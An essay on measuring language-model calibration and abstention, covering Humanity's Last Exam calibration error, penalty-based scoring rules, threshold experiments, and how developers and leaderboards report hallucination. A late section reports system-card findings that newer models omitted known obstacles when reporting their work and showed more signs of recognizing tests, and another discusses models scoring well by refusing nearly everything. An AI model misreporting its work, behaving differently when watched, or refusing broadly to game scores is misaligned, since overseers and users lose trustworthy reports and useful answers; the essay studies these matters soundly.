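GPT-4o's figures imply that its recorded confidence averaged between 82% and 92% on questions it almost always got wrong. Phan and colleagues took such results as a sign of hallucination and argued that a model should recognize its own uncertainty on questions this hard.

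The question selection accounts for some of this overconfidence. A short-answer question was accepted only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. This would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model were right on nine in ten of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, the filter would remove the nine questions it got right and keep the one it got wrong.

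But the filter can't be the main cause, because the four models that weren't used in the filtering still had errors of 73 to 87. The four that were used, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had errors of 83 to 89. Different models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the filter may have affected the other four as well.

### Current figures on the exam

Calibration errors have since fallen. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. On Scale Labs' page for the same benchmark as of December 2026, the leader has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The runner-up has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest on the board. Of the 53 entries with a listed calibration error, 25 are still above 70, but none of those is among the 18 most accurate models. Two other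 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, have no calibration error listed.

Much of this improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that stated 100% every time would have a calibration error roughly equal to its error rate, so it would score about 97 with GPT-4o's accuracy and about 45 with the current leader's. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives names for some of the scores on the board in May 2026, and the last column below adds the error each model would have had if it had always claimed certainty:

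| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error of 51 was far lower than the figures from early 2025, but it was barely better calibrated than a model that claimed certainty on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate but beat that baseline by much more. One model on the 2025 leaderboard had an error of 34 with an accuracy of only 20.3%, so a model with low accuracy isn't necessarily badly calibrated.

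Mistakes in the answer key also inflate calibration error, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions and answers and ran Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the full set, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the questions that needed revision, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases the error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the model's confidence had barely changed and only the grading had improved.

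Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy alone. Calibration may get less attention on HLE-Diamond, the refined successor to HLE, than it did on the original. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original as a legacy test and scores HLE-Diamond only on whether the model's single answer is correct.

### Always wrong, perfectly calibrated

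Kalai and colleagues object to treating HLE's calibration error as a measure of hallucination. Their 2025 preprint, published by OpenAI, already included this objection. They point out that a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

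The first model arguably isn't hallucinating when it marks an answer "0% confident", since it hardly presents the answer as fact, but this depends on whether the reader sees the percentage and acts on it. Kalai and colleagues accept that stating confidence after an answer can be useful, but point out that some users disregard warnings of low confidence. For those users it may be better to withhold the answer. In ordinary use, chatbots seldom attach a percentage, so the reader would see only the wrong answer.

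The second case shows a practical weakness in the leaderboard. Calibration error has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an error of 89, only overconfidence could explain it. But the current leader's accuracy of 54.8% and error of 39 could in principle come from a model that states about 94% every time or from one that states about 16%. The first is far more likely, given how models usually behave, and publishing each model's average confidence would settle the question.

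HLE reports accuracy next to calibration error, which exposes the first case, since that model would have an accuracy of zero, but not milder versions. Suppose two models each get half their answers right. One states 100% confidence on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones, and the other states 50% on everything. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a calibration error of zero, yet a user could tell which answers are right only from the first model's confidence. The Brier score does distinguish them, giving 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

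But the original objection also applies to the Brier score. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, and a perfect log score too, because it predicted its failures exactly. All these scores evaluate the confidence and take the answer as given. To penalize a model for giving a wrong answer in which it had low confidence, a metric has to score that answer lower than declining to answer.

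## Scoring that gives credit for not answering

Many human exams discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers, and evaluators can grade language models the same way. The size of the deduction determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

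p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only if p is above the correctness threshold t:

t = L/(1 + L)

Moon credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper was on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting uncertain cases. The table gives the threshold for four penalties and the average score a well-calibrated model would get for answering at three levels of confidence.

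| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answering at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, and the second is the net score, which AA-Omniscience uses. In the last row, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones.

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p points on average, which is better than abstaining when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to the penalty version. With t = 0.75, the scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3, which is the penalty version with L = 3. The conversion changes every score in the same way, so it can't change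 how models rank. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version with a reward because it is easier to understand.

The choice of version does affect the reported numbers. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 0 in the penalty version with L = 3 and 75% in the reward version. When Moon compared two ways of getting models to abstain at a 90% threshold, the difference between them was 0.063 points per question on the penalty scale and 0.006 on the reward scale.

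*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The expected score for answering is p − t. This version also connects thresholds to the Brier score. Suppose a model states confidence c, and the evaluator counts it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. That equals half a point for being correct, minus half the Brier penalty. As with the Brier score, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being correct. But a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, while here it gets 0, the same as a model that never answers.

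### Stating the rule in the question

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about, but it doesn't specify how confident the model should be. If an evaluator applies a penalty for wrong answers only when adding up the scores, the model has no basis for choosing whether to answer at 60% confidence. A model that abstains below 90% will score badly if the penalty turns out to be zero, but we can infer little about its judgment from that score.

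Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, questions that tell the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. For a threshold of 75%, they add an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%, and say that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For ordinary accuracy, they tell the model to always make its best guess instead of abstaining. They want evaluators to add such instructions to existing benchmarks, because separate tests of hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards. In a 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's coauthors, calls the goal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model should say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below the target for that context. Unlike ordinary calibration, this doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

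With an open rubric, a cautious model doesn't have to score lower on accuracy. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on SimpleQA once the researchers told both models to guess.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used the check described earlier for Gemini 3 Pro, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question are inconsistent. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without the check, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with one. When the prompt included an instruction never to abstain, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers.

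Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
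| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy with no stated rule, but raised every score when the rule was stated, including at penalties of 3 and 9. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check in the first case and adopt it in the second.

The gains in the "accuracy, rule stated" column are weaker evidence than they look, because they are only one or two points and come from the changed check, which never abstains. A developer who knew that a test measured accuracy could use that version without an open rubric. The third column also shows that an error penalty rewards the original check even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. The open rubric adds a way for one system to determine when to guess and when to abstain, so it can do well on both kinds of test.

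The models did respond to the stated rule to some extent. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose. At L = 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 even without the check. The instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by nine points.

The models still answered far too often when errors were heavily penalized. Without the check, all four would have scored higher at both L = 3 and L = 9 by abstaining on every question. The table allows a rough estimate of how much the check can help at these penalties. With no rule stated, Gemini 3 Pro with the check was right on 61% of questions and wrong on about 9%, which gives a score of about 0.34 at L = 3 and about −0.20 at L = 9.

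This was a demonstration on one benchmark with default settings. The check is expensive because every question requires two answers and a comparison, and the whole experiment cost $2,779.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model might abstain more under an open rubric just because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered 500 trivia questions with no rule and with Kalai and colleagues' rule at three thresholds. Moon then repeated all of this with a line added to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions the checkpoints abstained on.

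| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

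With the line in place, the checkpoints already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so there was little room for an increase. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

The decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. A model that abstains on a question at a 50% threshold should also abstain at 90%, unless the stated threshold itself changes its confidence. Without the extra line, the checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint was on 40%.

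One possible explanation is that small models can't estimate their chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer with a probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Some may have relied more on their own assessment of the answer than on the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet on ordinary questions with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

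The wording of the rule had a much larger effect than the threshold. Moon expressed the same 75% rule in three other ways, and abstention ranged from 10% to 35%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention. An evaluator who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the models were responding to a high threshold.

### Other tests of stated stakes

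Moon's models are small, but larger ones have shown similar problems. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points, but not how confident they should be before answering. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong.

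The prompt may be part of the reason, because it gave the scoring rule followed by a request for the model's "best answer". But Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it made almost no difference.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a clearer response to thresholds. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. By the formula they fitted to its decisions, it would need about 96% confidence for even odds of answering at a 75% threshold.

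Gemma 3 27B erred in the other direction. With the same prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a 100% threshold. Gemma's later results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold, but not that it will with a typical prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues also found direct evidence that at least one model, Gemma, uses an internal confidence signal to decide whether to answer. They identified a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the pattern at full strength and on 7.0% when they added it. The signal wasn't very accurate, though. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions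 it answered when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least.

In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues changed both the reward for abstaining and the penalty for an error. In their standard prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 70%. The prompt also includes a request for the model's confidence and a list of principles such as truthfulness and humility. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

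Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 barely changed the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. But GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating expected scores in either case. If abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, a model would score highest by abstaining on everything, and GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right.

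Moon suggests a way to reconcile this with the flat response to Kalai and colleagues' rule, in which the threshold is also the reward for abstaining. Perhaps a model's behavior depends on whether abstaining earns anything, but much less on how much it earns. That would also fit the results of Wang and colleagues, who gave 0 points for abstaining. It wouldn't explain why the four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more at higher thresholds. Those were among the strongest models of late 2025, so greater ability may be part of the reason. None of these tests included the leading models of December 2026.

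### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its confidence but doesn't act on the estimate, other software can decide whether to show its answer. The model answers every question, and the software shows only the answers with confidence above the threshold t. The operator can then change t without relying on the model to apply it correctly, and raising t never increases coverage.

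Wang and colleagues applied this method to the confidence their ten models had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, it raised every model's score. On a scale that divides each score by 1 + L, GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten scores remained below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. The method depends on accurate confidence figures, and Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% on average with a calibration error of 50 points. The method helped less on GPQA Diamond, because the models were already much more accurate there. Gemini 3 Flash's average score on that test, across all penalties, rose from 0.366 to 0.386.

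Rescaling the confidence first can help. Moon took P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true, and adjusted it using questions with known answers. With a threshold on the adjusted figure, the 12 checkpoints behaved much more sensibly than they did with the "I abstain" line:

| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Coverage with the outside threshold | Accuracy of answers shown |
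|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold (last column) had a clear advantage at 50%, but at 75% it gained only about 0.01 reward points per question over always abstaining.

This confidence adjustment may not carry over to other questions. When Moon moved it from TriviaQA to PopQA, the program showed too many wrong answers. Moving it from PopQA to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which did less harm. The adjustment also depends on the number of questions used to make it. For one model at the 75% threshold, adjusting with 100 questions scored lower than always abstaining, while adjusting with 200 scored higher.

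Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector instead of rescaling an existing confidence score. They had Qwen3-14B produce four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained a second version of the model to predict whether an answer was right, given the question and the answer. Compared with a threshold on rescaled P(True), the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different question set, the selector also beat the P(True) threshold but still scored lower than always abstaining would.

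An outside threshold doesn't always beat the model's own judgment. Zong and colleagues compared their prompt, at the same coverage, with a program that ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the top ones. The program did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of answers wrong against 35.5% for the prompt. The two were nearly equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the prompt did better for Llama 3 8B, with 51.5% wrong against 57.1% for the program.

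### Objections to stated penalties

Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and their results suggest that the difference matters. Grok 4 scored 0.22 at L = 1 with the rule stated but 0.02 on the same questions without one, so the higher score would be a poor guide to its behavior in a conversation where nobody mentions a rule. Open rubrics seem better suited to a company that builds a product on a model and can write a threshold into its standing instructions.

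An evaluator could instead leave the rule unstated and set the penalty for a wrong answer question by question, making it larger for a drug dose than for a film's release date. That would test whether a model can judge how serious an error is. But evaluators would first have to agree on how serious each error is, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be difficult.

Any single penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can change which model scores highest. With no rule stated in the prompt, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead of both when scored at L = 1. When the prompt states the L = 1 rule, Claude Opus 4.5 is behind both again. Kalai and colleagues recommend testing models at a range of penalties, which would at least let readers look up results at the penalty closest to their needs.

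Averaging the results into one figure brings the problem back, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each penalty. On the penalty scale, the largest penalty tends to affect the average most. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's results without the check or a stated rule work out to 0.71 at L = 0 and about −1.8 at L = 9. The reward scale avoids this because every score lies between 0 and 1.

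I find the lack of room for hedged answers a more serious problem. Suppose a model is 60% sure that someone's birthday is September 10. With L = 3 it should abstain, yet a user who can check the date might well prefer "possibly September 10" to "I don't know". If the model hedges, the grader has to treat the response as either a full answer or an abstention, and graders can disagree about which. Moon graded responses with a language model that judged their content and with a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". For one reasoning model, the language-model grader counted 20% of responses as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

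Averaging the score over all thresholds, which links this kind of scoring to the Brier score, would give a hedged answer appropriate credit, but only if the model outputs its confidence as a number. Someone would have to assign a number to verbal hedges such as "possibly".

### Scoring well by refusing

At a 75% threshold, a program that abstains on every question would have beaten all 12 of Moon's checkpoints under the rule as Kalai and colleagues word it. It would also have beaten the four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment. A developer who cared only about such a score could score respectably by making a model refuse almost every question.

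The share of given answers that are wrong is even easier to improve by abstaining, because it leaves out abstentions. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the PopQA questions. About 12% of those answers were wrong, the lowest error rate of any method they tried on that model. The model also withheld 99.4% of the answers it could have got right. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions under the same instruction.

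Their solution is to ask for a best guess after every abstention. This shows which abstentions prevented an error and which ones withheld a correct answer. They combine the two into one score:

J = share of wrong answers withheld + share of correct answers given − 1

A model scores 0 if it abstains on everything or answers everything, and 1 if it withholds exactly its wrong answers. Llama 3 8B scored 0.006 with the simple instruction and 0.490 with the I-CALM prompt, while GPT-5 mini scored 0.345 and 0.444.

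J exposes indiscriminate refusal, but it doesn't reflect how heavily errors are penalized. With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right. Under the prompt's payoffs, answering scores better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 70%, so the model averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by abstaining every time.

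Including a test with no penalty makes abstaining on everything less attractive, since doing so scores 0 there and Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.71. Publishing coverage next to every score would also make blanket abstention obvious. But the scoring rule may still be sound when always abstaining scores highest at L = 3. If a wrong answer harms someone three times as much as a right one helps, that person would be better off with no answers to questions like SimpleQA's than with all the answers these four models gave without the check.

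## What leaderboards and developers report

Once a model's answers have been graded as right, wrong or missing, a score that penalizes wrong answers takes one subtraction to compute. In late 2026, outside testers publish most of these scores. Developers' launch posts focus on how much work a model completes and what it costs.

### Launch posts

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 17, 2026, has the heading "A new standard for professional work" and gives costs alongside many of its scores. As Newsroom America reported, Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. A business choosing a model would want this information, but it would also want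 to know how often the finished work looks right but is wrong, which it can't learn from a score and a price.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with examples of what the models did before release, including designing three working electronic devices and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These successes are impressive, but readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many tasks the models attempted. Anthropic also reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models, which is a claim about fluency. The results table has no calibration figure.

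One test that OpenAI cited, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, does treat false statements separately. A panel of three judges grades its 120 legal assignments. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, also checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A well-written brief that contains an invented fact therefore scores the same as handing in nothing, so the error penalty L is zero.

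### GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate

OpenAI included a hallucination rate in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then changed the figures twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. The first copies, from the afternoon of September 3, gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the next evening. Astra hallucinates about a third as often as Sol according to the original figures, and about a fifth as often according to the temporary ones.

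OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate. That noise is about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

The number of test items would help readers judge the change, but the system card omits it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed this out to Forlini and said the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation". With 200 items, a model with a true rate of 4.2% would usually score between 1.4% and 7%, so the same model could easily score 4.2% on one run and 2% on another. With 5,000 items, it would usually score between 3.6% and 4.8%, and a drop to 2% would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

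A developer could use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain an error, so a reader also needs to know which one is reported. If errors are independent, a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong will make at least one error in about 5% of its five-claim answers.

Other scores in the post changed too, and not always in OpenAI's favor. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of hard math problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes like these didn't surprise him. He would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. If OpenAI had done that, readers would know whether the 2% was a mistake or a different measurement.

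### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for calibration in its chapters on hallucinations, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) or how well OpenAI can monitor the model. The hallucinations chapter starts on page 19, and the alignment chapter runs from page 20 to page 43. The monitoring chapter that follows is nearly 30 pages long.

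The hallucination chapter's only subsection covers cases that users flagged. Such a test concentrates on prompts where a model has already gone wrong, so its hallucination rates should be higher than in ordinary use. If the flags came from conversations with older models, those models will also look worse than they should compared with a new one. Filtering the questions caused the same problem on Humanity's Last Exam.

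OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) highlights seven points about the launch, on subjects such as cyberattack capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). None is about hallucination or calibration. In the full card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to them. This concerns warnings on sensitive topics more than factual doubt, though readers might not always find the two easy to tell apart.

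The cards are also a poor record of progress over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare safety scores from earlier cards with the newest ones. Its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Scores can also change within one card. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier test.

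### Obstacles that a model leaves out

OpenAI does test whether its agents admit when they are stuck, which is close to testing abstention. The September card includes two tests under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops the work, such as a missing file.

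In highlights from the card, reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its two newest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI adds in the launch post that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently mention obstacles when told to, so the omissions are at least partly a default behavior.

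A grading rule could produce this behavior. If a grader reads an agent's final report without checking the files, a report that doesn't mention the missing file may score higher than one that does. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2. Astra got better at professional tasks and worse at mentioning obstacles in the same release, but OpenAI presumably changed many other things between the two models.

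The blocker tests are also narrower than a test of calibration, because they check only whether a model reports an obstacle it has already met. A model could do well on them and still be badly overconfident, since they don't cover cases where it knows of no obstacle and wrongly concludes that it has finished the job. The results may also be too favorable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was in a test, and a model that recognizes a test may report obstacles more faithfully there than in real work.

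### Where each measure appears

Someone comparing new models has to collect the figures from several places:

| Measure | Where readers can find it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or tasks completed | Launch posts for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2; Artificial Analysis for both of these and for Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Preference rating | One Elo rating in the Claude Fable 5.2 table; Arena |
| Hallucination rate | One line in the GPT-6 Astra launch table and a chapter in its system card; AA-Omniscience |
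| Unmentioned obstacles | OpenAI's system cards |
| Net score | AA-Omniscience |
| Abstention | AA-Omniscience, by subtraction, but mixed with partial answers |
| Calibration error | Scale Labs' page for Humanity's Last Exam |

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience appears in three of the seven rows. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

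The models answer from memory, without search tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classifies each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

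The benchmark reports accuracy, the net score and a hallucination rate. If p, i and a are the numbers of partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Answering raises the expected net score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be correct, but the instructions don't include this threshold. They are equally consistent with a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, which would put the threshold at 90%. A model that declines to answer whenever it is less than 90% confident is therefore arguably following the instructions, but it forgoes an average of 0.4 points on each question where it is 70% confident.

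At launch, only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no real model came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October. It removed the questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, corrected others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Models scored two points lower on average than on the old version, so the new questions can't explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 at launch to 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 by December. The Fable entry is labeled "Default Fallback", so another model may have answered some questions that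 Fable declined for safety reasons.

Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, which shows that the sample is representative. These results can't show whether developers train on the public questions, which had only just come out, but a gap that opened later would suggest that they do.

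### How two models can both look best

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable's rate works out to about 57%, since it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and failed to get 21% right. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

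The two figures have different denominators. The net score counts every question, while the hallucination rate leaves out the ones that the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. A user who receives an answer needs a third figure, the share of given answers that are wrong, which is not among the three that Artificial Analysis publishes. It can be estimated from them, leaving partial answers aside. The table does this for Fable and for four models from the 2025 launch, which answered the older set of questions:

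| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or none | Net score | Wrong, of all not correct | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58% |

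Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table and the highest share of wrong answers among those it gave. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, which lowers the hallucination rate, but it got so few questions right that more than half of its answers were wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than other models of similar accuracy. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't mean that someone using Haiku for questions like these could rely on its answers.

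A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. This fits OpenAI's argument that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate.

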